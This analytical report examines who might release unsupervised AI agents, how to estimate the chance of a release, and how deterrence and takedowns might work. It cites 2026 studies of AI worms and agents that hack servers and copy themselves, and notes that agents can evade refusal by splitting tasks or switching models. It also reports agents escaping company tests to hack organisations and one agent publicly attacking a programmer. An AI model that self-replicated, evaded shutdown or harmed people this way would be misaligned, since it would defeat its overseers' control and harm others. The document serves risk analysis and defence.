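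Public statements can show which arguments are spreading and how a person might later defend their actions. They can also suggest who might be open to persuasion. Someone who wants to protect AI systems could be moved by the argument that released systems would have nobody to look after them, but that argument would not sway someone who wants to cause damage.

### People who would want mass harm

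Phil Torres, a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has tried to work out who would destroy humanity if they could. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres compares two worlds. In the first, almost everybody has access to many weapons that could end the world. In the second, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The first world is safer, despite having more weapons and more people with access to them, if everyone in it is peaceful and some people in the second want to use the weapon.

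An early version of the typology, IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, listed AI itself first among four kinds of agent that might end humanity. Torres's later work sorts the people into four groups:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end, usually so that something better can follow. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800.
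- Misguided moral actors think that ending humanity would be right. The usual example is a strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering and might conclude that a painless end to all life would be best. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this in 1958 as an objection to the theory, and almost everyone sympathetic to the theory rejects the conclusion.
- Ecoterrorists of the most radical kind want to save nature from people. In 1972 the Chicago police arrested two students who had planned to kill most of humanity with bacteria and start again with a chosen few.
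- Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons, often rage. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school shooters of 1999, had written that he wanted to kill mankind.

These cases show that the wish exists, but none of these people came close to carrying it out. Aum had money, trained chemists and its own laboratories, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. The Chicago students had a plan and some bacterial cultures. Harris had guns and home-made bombs, the largest of which didn't go off. As far as anyone knows, the philosophers have only written papers.

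Estimates of how many such people exist are poor. Hendrycks and colleagues note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population, and suggest that some people who lose their livelihoods to AI may want revenge. But 3% of American adults is about 8 million people, and almost none of them attempt mass murder. Lacking a conscience is closer to being indifferent to others than to wanting to kill them. Someone who has lost their job to AI also has little obvious reason to release more of it.

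Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* better explains why the threat has stayed small. People who want to kill on a huge scale are somewhat rare, and they generally lack the means. Bengio worries that AI could provide the means, because a person with a sufficiently capable system would only need to tell it to kill. ChaosGPT received roughly that instruction in 2023 and accomplished nothing, but current models are far more capable. Torres's framework assumes that a dangerous person has to find a weapon and use it, but someone with an AI agent could give it the goal and leave it to find the weapon.

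But an uncontrolled agent wouldn't suit everyone on Torres's list. A later reassessment, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts such people by the outcome they want: the death of a large part of humanity, the collapse of civilisation, a worldwide war, or extinction, which is the only one that leaves no survivors. Aum's members expected to live through the apocalypse, and the Chicago students meant to vaccinate their friends. Groups like these would need an agent that spared the people they wanted to survive, so they would have a strong reason to keep control of it.

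Statements of intent can sometimes identify one of these people before they act. A classmate's parents reported Harris's threatening website to the sheriff's office a year before the attack. An investigator drafted a request to search his house but never took it to a judge. Presumably many other angry teenagers have written something similar and never hurt anyone.

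## Laboratory tests and a model of how many people could release an agent

ChaosGPT's operator told it to destroy humanity, but it did little more than post threatening tweets. Three sets of tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how well newer agents can break into computers, copy themselves and keep running. The results suggest how much skill and money someone who wanted to release an agent would still need, though the tests don't measure anyone's motives.

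### The Toronto worm

In June 2026 a group led from the University of Toronto announced a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated imitation of a company network, made up of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), and had no human help once a run had started.

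On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and started copies of itself on 20.4. (The paper's figure of 73.8% is a share of the 31.3 flaws the worm found.) Only 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but other copies kept trying. The worm also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Patching one flaw wouldn't stop a worm like this, though it would have stopped WannaCry.

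The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or a firewall. In the main runs, all the copies used a shared pool of the researchers' GPUs, so the worm didn't have to set up its model on stolen hardware. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts.

Security experts disagreed about how worrying this was. Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm...* (2026) quotes Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security non-profit and was alarmed that a free model now "just sort of grinds relentlessly" until it finds a way in. Jamieson O'Reilly, who breaks into companies' systems to test them, thought real monitoring and login barriers could change the outcome dramatically. He also said that a worm carrying its own model has to move very large files, which defenders can notice, though this will help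 them less as models shrink. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) quotes Dan Lahav of the security company Irregular as saying that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and can set off alarms.

These views are compatible, since a clumsy worm might fail at a bank but succeed at a small firm where nobody is watching. Defenders would also have some time to respond, because the prototype took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer's infections doubled in seconds.

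Running such a worm is cheap, but building one "still demands technical expertise", according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install copies, so the researchers wrote tools to help it. They have withheld the code, so anyone trying to repeat the result would have to redo that work, though a good coding agent could presumably do part of it.

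### Palisade's replication study

A month earlier, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had tested whether an agent could copy a whole language model to another machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The agents sometimes refused, and the published success rates exclude those attempts.

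| Model running the agent | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 81% | 73% |

The GPT and Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Their scores show that a closed model can install an open one, but not that it can escape. For someone determined to release an open-weight model, the higher figures are probably the better guide, because they can just try again after a refusal. With a closed model, each refusal also gives the company a chance to notice and close the account.

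The agents ran on free, general-purpose software. Renting the hardware cost $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen models, or $168 to $336 a week, and $5 to $8 an hour for the largest. In one demonstration, a person gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt at the start, and it copied itself from one machine through three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Releasing an agent against servers like these therefore takes little money and not much skill. But each server had one easy flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an agent could find them, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. On the open internet, the agent would have to find vulnerable servers that also had large GPUs, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

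An agent keeps spreading only if each copy makes at least one more, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy needs about three suitable servers to try. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent with a list of suitable servers might make one in an afternoon, but without a list it might never find a second suitable one.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems, as calling the agent "a worm with a planner attached". Other experts pointed out that the agents had copied themselves only because the researchers told them to, and were more worried about criminals using AI for familiar attacks. Their first point is reassuring about AI that escapes by itself, but much less so about deliberate release, because a releaser would also tell the agent to copy itself.

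### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the steps of replication separately with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover getting money and computers, copying a model's weights, installing copies and keeping them running. In the first results, from April 2025, AISI reported that the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent servers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted.

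The latest published scores seem to be those in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the third quarter of 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. One reason is that scores on separate tests overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole process. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of five consecutive steps would complete all five about 8% of the time without retries.

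These scores are more than a year old and probably too low for current models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two newer models then considerably exceeded that trend.

RepliBench also tests an agent working alone, but someone who wants to release an agent can help it by passing the identity check, opening the accounts and paying the first month's bill. A deliberate release therefore requires less of the agent than an escape does.

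### How agents compare with worms

Five differences between worms and agents affect who might want to release an agent. The estimates of how much work past worms took come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI.

| Feature | Worm | AI agent | Makes release more attractive to | Makes release less attractive to |
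| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill required | Two weeks' work for ILOVEYOU, at least a year's for WannaCry | A page of instructions, but far more to get past real defences | Curious people and would-be attackers who can't program | People who want programmers' respect |
| Running costs | None, as victims' machines do the work | A dollar or more an hour, unless it steals computing | People who expect it to earn money | Teenagers and hobbyists |
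| Adaptation after release | Fails once people fix the flaws it uses | Can try something else | People who want lasting income or damage | People who want a stunt that ends |
| Predictability | Follows fixed code, though authors misjudge its spread | Can behave differently each time | Curious people | Criminals and states that need to limit side effects |
| Watching and taking credit | Author sees little, but can sign the code | Can post in public and report back | People who want an audience | People who fear being traced |

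The difference in skill probably matters most. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms and found that lower-skilled people released many of them up to 2004 and apparently none afterwards. They attribute this to better security, especially Microsoft's, and think many such people would release worms again if they could. Their explanation may be partly right, but virus-writing groups were also shrinking in those years, so fewer people may have wanted to release worms.

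Adaptation makes it harder to set limits in advance. Welchia's author could program the worm to delete itself on a set date and expect that to work. The Toronto worm could change its own code, so Guan and colleagues didn't rely on its logs alone to measure how far it had spread. Someone who releases such an agent for a cause can be less sure that it will stop when they want it to.

Being able to watch an agent makes release more appealing to curious people, but it may also keep them from giving up control completely. Morris tried to have his worm send back a single byte per message, whereas an agent can write its operator a daily report. An agent is less useful than a worm for winning programmers' respect, since writing a page of instructions takes little skill. Wen got attention for building Automaton, but few people can name anyone who only started one.

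### The chance of at least one release

Suppose that N people are able to release a certain kind of agent, and that each does so in a given year with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that one person holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that they all do is (1 − p)^N. So:

P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100,000, the results are:

| People able to release it (N) | Expected releases a year | Chance of at least one |
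| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The people in the bottom row are no more willing to release an agent than those in the top row. Better models and cheaper hardware can make a release almost certain just by increasing N.

N depends on the kind of agent. Anyone who can install OpenClaw can start an unsupervised agent, and the Rathbun operator has already done so. For an agent that breaks into servers and takes its model with it, N is unknown, and there is no well-documented case of anyone releasing one outside a laboratory.

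The value of p is also a guess, but Halstead and Righetti provide a comparison. They asked experts how likely it was that at least one member of each class of attacker would release a data-destroying worm within a year, if able to. The median expert said 85% for individual professional hackers, of whom there are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, which implies a p between about one in 5,000 and one in 53,000. For hobbyists, who number roughly a million, the median expert said 90%, which implies a p of about one in 430,000. Only four experts answered, and an answer near 100% does little to narrow down p, because it would fit ten willing people or a thousand. One in 100,000 is at least within the range of these guesses.

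N should count the same kind of people as the release rate it is multiplied by. Gordon's 1994 figures, at most 4,500 virus writers and about 150 viruses in the wild written by perhaps 100 people, imply that at least 2% of virus writers had a virus in the wild, although someone else may have released it. But virus writers had already decided to write a virus, and many more programmers could have written one and never did. Applying the 2% to 100,000 people who are merely able to release an agent would predict 2,000 releases, which is far too many.

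### Testing the assumptions

People's decisions are correlated because they read the same news, get the same new models and copy each other, as happened within days of the release of Mirai's code. Suppose p is zero in half of all years and two in 100,000 in the rest. The average is still one in 100,000, but with 100,000 people the chance of a release in a given year falls from 63% to 43%. The releases also come in clusters, with an average of two in each year when p is above zero. Halstead and Righetti modelled only the first major attack for a related reason, which is that it might either prompt better security or inspire imitators.

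The probability p also varies from person to person. This hardly matters by itself, because when the probabilities are small the result depends almost entirely on their sum. It matters more whether the people who become able to release an agent next year resemble those who already can. Halstead and Righetti report that willingness declines with sophistication, but their figures are for whole classes. Their median estimates were 99% for about a million hobbyists and 3% for the five or so most capable states. Per actor the order reverses, to roughly one in 200,000 for each hobbyist and one in 170 for each state. They write that they should probably have treated the number of actors separately. We therefore don't know whether p will rise or fall as N grows, except that it should rise if a release takes less effort, since some people would spend an evening on one but not two months.

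The model's worst assumption is that every release does equal harm. MJ Rathbun insulted a programmer, and the automaton with the best records wrote sales material that nobody wanted. Among 100,000 people, the chance of at least one release is 63% a year, but if only one release in 100 does serious damage, the chance of a damaging one is about 1%. With a million people, it is still only about 10%. Somebody may well be almost certain to release an agent that will almost certainly do little harm. The expectation of little harm is less secure, because it depends on how capable the agents are.

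### The apocalyptic residual and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He called the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if doing so would badly harm them, the "apocalyptic residual". They pose little danger while only a state has the resources to destroy a city, but even a very small number of them could be enough if a new technology let any individual do it with few resources.

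The formula shows why it would be hard to prevent a release by changing people's minds. If 1,000 people are able to release an agent and p is one in 100,000, halving p halves the risk. With a million people, halving p reduces the chance of a release only from 99.995% to 99.3%, and p would have to fall a thousandfold to bring that chance down to 1%. For the residual, the people who do want mass destruction, p must be much lower to begin with, since most people who might release an agent don't want to destroy anything. People in the residual would also need an agent capable of mass destruction, which none of these tests came close to showing.

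People who mean well can cause a similar problem, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people could take an action alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

Suppose that people's estimates of a release's value follow a bell curve centered on the true value. Suppose also that the release is so harmful that only someone who overestimated its value by more than four standard deviations would think it a good idea. About one person in 32,000 would make that mistake, and among 100,000 people the chance that at least one would is 96%.

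The curse fits people who release software for a cause, such as Welchia's author, if the note in the worm was sincere. It fits the Rathbun operator much less well, because someone who is merely curious may never ask whether a release is good for the world. People who act for status or money may not ask either.

A person can partly correct for the curse by asking why everyone else who could have acted has held back. This works best in a small group whose members have all considered whether to act, such as a few laboratories with the same dangerous result. It works less well for AI agents because most people who could release one have never thought about it, so their inaction is only weak evidence that releasing one would be a mistake.

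## What experiments and police records show about deterrence

If a million people could release an AI agent, no law or warning would stop all of them. Laws and warnings could still make releases rarer, which is worth doing if each one causes some harm. Deterring someone means giving them a reason to hold back. Deterrence by certainty raises the chance of getting caught, and deterrence by severity raises the penalty. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, so that trying seems pointless.

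One antivirus researcher who wrote to Gordon used smoking in Hong Kong's lifts to explain the certainty and severity of punishment. The fine was HK$5,000, but he often smelled smoke and had never heard of anyone paying. He thought a fine of HK$100 would soon stop the smokers if inspectors caught at least half of them. If half were caught, each cigarette would cost a smoker HK$50 in fines on average. A HK$5,000 fine has the same average cost when the chance of being caught is 1%, but most people probably treat a chance that small as zero.

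### Virus writers after the arrest of David Smith

In *Virus Writers: The End of The Innocence?* (2000), Gordon looked at whether David Smith's arrest for releasing Melissa had affected other virus writers. All 11 people from the virus-writing scene who answered said it had made no difference and never would. Among antivirus researchers, eight thought the arrest had had an effect, seven thought it hadn't, and one said maybe.

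The virus writers' comments were more mixed than their votes. One thought the arrest had probably put off a few kids who might have written viruses for fun. Another said some authors had become more careful about signing their work and about whom they gave it to. A third said the scene had lost an important server when the man who ran it at his workplace lost his job, and that people were now afraid to release information. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had been frightened into leaving. Bontchev told Gordon that many very active virus writers had "retired" after the arrest, though he expected the effect to wear off.

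Gordon also counted the new viruses that appeared in the wild each month and found no obvious drop after four well-known cases. This is weak evidence against deterrence. Her monthly counts began in January 1996, two months after a British court had jailed one of the four, Christopher Pile. The case of Chen Ing-hau of Taiwan, who wrote the CIH virus, was unlikely to deter anyone. He had faced no charge, because prosecutors needed a complaint from a victim and had none, and technology companies competed to hire him.

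At DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, Gordon asked 161 people how they would react to a law against writing self-replicating code. A sizeable group said they would be more likely to write some, mostly because they thought the law would violate free speech. People can easily say this to a researcher without acting on it, and Gordon herself wondered how many would follow through. Her question was also about writing code, and a law against releasing it would give people much less reason to object on free speech grounds.

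Gordon found no sign that arrests or tougher laws had reduced the virus problem. She wanted to spend the money on education and reserve prosecution for people who clearly meant to cause damage. Her data support her conclusion about arrests and laws better than her case for education, since she didn't measure what education achieved.

### A warning shown to intruders

Gordon had no comparison group, so she couldn't tell what would have happened without the arrests. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They put computers on the internet for hackers to break into, 86 in a first trial and 502 in a second. Some of the computers, chosen at random, showed intruders a warning after they broke in. The researchers recorded 1,058 break-ins in the first trial and 3,768 in the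 second.

Intruders who saw the warning banner stayed for less time, though they didn't leave at once and they came back just as often. The banner made them over 20% more likely to end a session sooner, according to *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a press release from START, the research consortium that helped to fund the work. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on machines with fast connections, perhaps because those are more useful to an attacker.

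The experiment with the warning banner is the best evidence here that a threat changes what computer offenders do, because the machines that showed the banner were chosen at random. The effect was small, though, and the people who saw the banner had already broken in. They could respond by leaving sooner, an option that someone who has released a worm doesn't have. The operator of an unsupervised agent can switch it off, so a warning might persuade him to do that earlier even if it didn't stop him from starting it.

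### A treaty that moved attacks elsewhere

*Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty under which countries help each other investigate computer crime. The paper compared denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks on computers in a country by at least 11.8%. Countries that had reserved the right not to co-operate fully saw no such drop.

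A summary from HKUST (2017), one author's university, gives a much larger figure of up to 68.7% for countries that enforced the whole treaty. But only 23 of the 106 countries had signed, and 12 of those had made reservations, so this figure depends on about 11 countries. Those countries may have been improving their network security at the same time.

The difference that reservations made suggests that attackers cared whether police could work across borders, which affects how certain they are to be caught. But attacks rose in countries outside the treaty, apparently because attackers chose targets there instead of stopping, so the treaty's effect on attacks worldwide is unclear. Malware writers have also avoided targets in particular countries, as when Conficker's first version spared machines with Ukrainian keyboards. Someone releasing an AI agent could also rent its server in a country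 that doesn't cooperate with foreign police.

### Arrests, seizures and advertising

The most detailed evidence about policing comes from booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Their customers are often teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks with decoy machines that posed as the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. They then modelled the weekly total from June 2016 to April 2019:

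ln(expected attacks) = trend + season + b

The term b applies only in the weeks after an event such as a raid, when it multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^b. For the FBI's raid of December 2018, b was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, there were roughly 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and the time of year. The change was statistically significant for five events.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
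| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackforums closes its market for booters, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

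Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, despite the drop in the Mirai row. Other things happened to booters that autumn, and attacks on France and Russia didn't fall significantly. Two other sentencings in the period, over Titaniumstresser and LizardStresser, coincided with no significant drop in attacks. Mirai's creators also avoided prison, so if their case did deter people, the publicity was probably the reason.

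Some of these matches could be coincidences, because Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and then matched them to events, with about a dozen candidates in under three years. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely for the largest events. After the Webstresser raid, attacks fell by 24% on the United States and by 29% on Germany and Poland, but more than doubled on the Netherlands, whose police had led the raid. The most likely reason for the Dutch increase is revenge. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from internet providers, also found that the FBI's December raid reduced attacks only temporarily.

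The cheapest measure, a set of Google adverts that cost a few thousand pounds, may have worked best. Britain's National Crime Agency ran them from December 2017 to June 2018. When young people in the UK searched for booters, the adverts told them that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK had been growing steadily but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before.

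Collier and colleagues argue that many customers believed booters were harmless and more or less legal, and that the adverts corrected this before newcomers bought their first attack. They don't think the adverts frightened people who had already weighed up the risks. If they are right, the adverts reached people who didn't know that using a booter was harmful or illegal, rather than people who didn't care. But the effect faded soon after the adverts ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

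### The largest raid on booters

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a much bigger operation. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then running, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more addresses. The researchers had four separate measures of attacks and hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw.

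The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. The second made almost no difference. The 20–40% estimate may be too high, because two of the four measures also showed a drop in attacks at Christmas 2021, when there was no raid.

The operation did more lasting damage to the people selling attacks. Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back, and one operator told his customers that the income was too risky. The seized sites that reappeared typically did so within a day, but they had lost 80–90% of their visitors. Customers evidently found other booters, since the number of attacks recovered. The people who kept going after the first wave were probably the most committed, which may be why the second wave achieved so little.

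The National Crime Agency also ran fake booters. People who registered on them later saw a warning, and police visited a few of them. The agency wanted customers to distrust every booter. On Hackforums, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest than five years earlier and far fewer claims that booters were legal. The same tactic might work against services such as Moltbunker that offer to keep agents running no matter who tries to stop them, because customers could never be sure that the police weren't running the service.

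### From rented attacks to released software

Booter customers resemble many of the people who might release an agent. They need little skill, and the motives for their attacks include curiosity, profit, ideology and harming competitors, according to Europol (reported in The Hacker News, 2026). Findings about what booter customers know and fear therefore probably also apply to people who might release agents, who may be just as unsure about what is legal.

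The findings about raids apply less well to releasing agents. A booter sells thousands of attacks from one website, so police can stop many customers at once by seizing it, but someone can start an agent at home without such a service. Booter attacks also usually last five or ten minutes, so a customer who loses his nerve can stop by not buying another, while someone who has released an agent beyond recall can't stop it by changing his mind.

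A temporary drop is also less useful when a single release could do lasting damage. Suppose people would otherwise release one dangerous agent a year on average, and a campaign cuts this by 30%, as the more effective raids did for attacks. The chance of at least one release in a year falls from 63% to 50%. If people would otherwise release ten a year, the chance stays above 99.9%, though there would be three fewer releases on average. A 30% cut therefore helps against common nuisances but can't be relied on to prevent a rare catastrophe.

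### Rewards for naming authors

In November 2003 Microsoft set aside $5 million to reward people who helped catch virus and worm authors. Microsoft (2003) offered the first two rewards, of $250,000 each, for help catching whoever had released the original Blaster worm and the author of Sobig. Both offers failed, although police arrested two people over later versions of Blaster.

The Sasser case went much better. According to Microsoft (2004), some people in Germany who knew about the reward programme approached the company, named the worm's author and asked whether they would qualify for a reward. Police arrested Sven Jaschan within seven days of the worm's release, and two informants shared $250,000 after his conviction. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that the tip came from one of Jaschan's classmates and that, as of July 2011, this was the only reward Microsoft had paid.

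The reward worked because Jaschan had let people at school know what he had done. This is common among malware writers who want status, since it is hard to gain a reputation without telling someone. Professional criminals have less reason to talk to outsiders, and the people who know about their crimes are often accomplices. Microsoft paid only informants who had no part in the crime, so most of them were ineligible. InformationWeek's *Informants Reap Rewards For Sasser Conviction* predicted that rewards would work less well as professionals replaced amateurs, and the record up to 2011 supports this prediction.

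The reward helped to catch Jaschan, but it didn't deter him. He released the first Netsky worm in February 2004, three months after Microsoft announced its well-publicised reward programme, and then wrote Sasser. He may not have heard of the programme, or may have trusted his friends not to report him. A reward for naming people who release AI agents would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. It could expose an operator who boasts, but not one like MJ Rathbun's, who seems to have told nobody until the story broke.

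### Who would be deterred, and by what

No experiment has tested deterrence on people who might release AI agents, so these judgements are inferences from the malware evidence.

| Motive | A likely penalty | A likely failure | Disapproval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | Probably, if they know about it | Little | Often |
| Status | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, from people they want to impress |
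| Profit | Yes, though many would hide better or move | Yes | Little |
| Ideology | Sometimes; a few would welcome a trial | Yes, unless the gesture is enough | Only from people who share the cause |
| The wish to do harm | Little | Probably the only thing that would | No |

Curious people should be the easiest to influence. Many are young, have no stake in the result and may not know that they are breaking the law. The virus-writing student whom Gordon interviewed quit after one of his victims confronted him, and MJ Rathbun's operator apologised and seems to have shut the agent down when its victim asked. A low chance of success would deter curious people much less, because they learn what they wanted to know even if an experiment fails, and trying again with an agent takes only an evening.

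People who want money respond to penalties and failure, but they don't always stop. Ancheta varied the timing of his installations to stay unnoticed, and booter operators moved to new web addresses. Denial may work better on them because they can compare expected earnings with costs, and the poor results of the early automatons have probably discouraged more people than any law has.

Disapproval can backfire with people who want status, depending on who expresses it. RAiD, who released the Toadie virus, enjoyed being the villain and being criticized by antivirus companies. Criticism from other programmers could have hurt more. At DEFCON, some people told Gordon that letting a virus escape by accident was stupid, and therefore worse than deliberately giving it to a friend. If people who build agents came to see an unwatched agent as a sign of incompetence, releasing one would no longer impress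 them.

Some people would ignore the risks of punishment, public outrage and failure. A performance artist who wants to release a swarm might regard a trial as publicity, outrage as a sign of success and a failed release as part of the work. Someone who expects to die in the catastrophe he causes has no reason to fear prison, although he would still care about failing. Programmers who work for a government are hard to deter because their own police won't arrest them. A careless hobbyist can't be deterred by a risk he doesn't know about, so the first step is to tell him about it.

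### When an agent breaks the law without instructions

A penalty can only deter an operator if the law applies to him. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company's computers is in much the same legal position as someone who releases a worm. It is harder to say whether the law applies when an operator told his agent to fix bugs or earn money and the agent broke in without being told to.

In the autumn of 2026, US lawyers and politicians debated this after agents had escaped from AI companies' tests and hacked other organisations. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports of the Hugging Face attack would make them read like an indictment that included a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

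But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Morris was convicted, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant meant to gain access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at the companies had told an agent to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he wouldn't turn to a charge under the current law. He also doubted that amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to apply to every technology in the same way.

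Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, disagreed. He argued that the first company whose agent did this could say it hadn't known, but that no company could say so after several incidents. He is persuasive about what companies would know, but that may not be enough. The provision used against Morris contains the word "intentionally", which is stricter than the "knowingly" it replaced. A company can know that its agents sometimes break out without intending the next break-in.

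The criminal case against an operator who releases an agent would depend heavily on what he had seen it do. If he learns from its logs that it broke into a server and he still leaves it running, a prosecutor could argue that he intended the unauthorized access that followed. An operator who never reads the logs has a better defence. US courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth as if he knew it, but carelessness alone is not enough. The law therefore gives operators some reason not to check what their agents do.

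A rule based on negligence would avoid this, because an operator could be liable for failing to take reasonable care, regardless of what he knew. Some of the people Johnson interviewed favoured civil lawsuits, new laws or action by state regulators. Others wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to fine AI companies for such attacks, though fining companies would do little to deter a hobbyist running an agent on a rented server.

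Defamation law already works partly in this way. In the United States, a private person who sues over a false and damaging statement generally has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who lets an agent research strangers and publish anything about them looks careless, so a private victim might well win. It is less clear whether an operator counts as the publisher of a post he has never read. Denying responsibility would be harder once he had read the post and left it online, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Even then, Shambaugh would have had to show that the post made false factual claims, because calling someone prejudiced is usually an opinion.

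Enforcing any of these rules also requires identifying a defendant. Shambaugh knew the operator only as an anonymous account, and the operator came forward by choice. A heavier penalty would not have helped anyone find them.

### Where a running agent can be stopped

If deterrence fails, somebody has to find the agent and cut off something it needs. Finding it may be the hardest part. As *Personality Self-Replicators* points out, an agent that copies only its text files looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. If it does no visible harm, nobody has much reason to look for it. Once somebody finds it, there are four main ways to stop it.

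- The hosting company can shut down the server. This works well when the agent uses an ordinary company and has a public website. It works badly when the agent hides its location or spreads its work across many machines that no single company owns.
- The model's provider can refuse its requests. The provider has to recognise them first, and an agent can split a suspicious task into pieces that each look innocent. It can also switch to another model.
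- Banks and card companies can cut off its money. Most of the agents built to support themselves use cryptocurrency instead, and they may be able to create new tokens faster than anyone can block the old ones. Some hosts also offer free servers.
- Security researchers can use a flaw in the agent's own software to disable it. This could reach many copies at once, but developers also fix flaws quickly, and breaking into strangers' servers to do it may be illegal.

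Evidence from booters suggests that payments are a better target than they seem. When PayPal closed the accounts of people selling attacks, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The rest apparently found switching too much trouble. Even if an agent already holds a cryptocurrency wallet, it can't earn anything without customers, and its human customers might not bother to pay in cryptocurrency.

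Software can persist or return after it has been disrupted. In 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a large botnet, and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Millions of machines were still infected with the Conficker worm years after defenders had cut it off from its creators. An agent that can copy itself could similarly recover from a single missed copy. Action is therefore far more likely to succeed while there are few copies.

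*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that companies prepare. Hosting companies could watch for servers that make frequent calls to language models, and financial firms could ask for proof of identity when a customer appears to be an agent. Both measures would also catch many agents doing ordinary, supervised work. A company that shuts down too many of those will lose customers, so most will probably hesitate until an agent has clearly done harm.

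### Deterring the operator and deterring the agent

The threat of prison can influence a person until he gives up the ability to stop the agent. After that, arresting him may warn others but won't stop the agent, even if he confesses and wants to help. If he has left an agent unsupervised but can still shut it down, he can decide to do so on any day, so it makes sense to punish him less if he shuts it down promptly and reports what it did. If the penalty were the same for shutting it down in the first hour as on the sixth day, the law would give him no reason to hurry.

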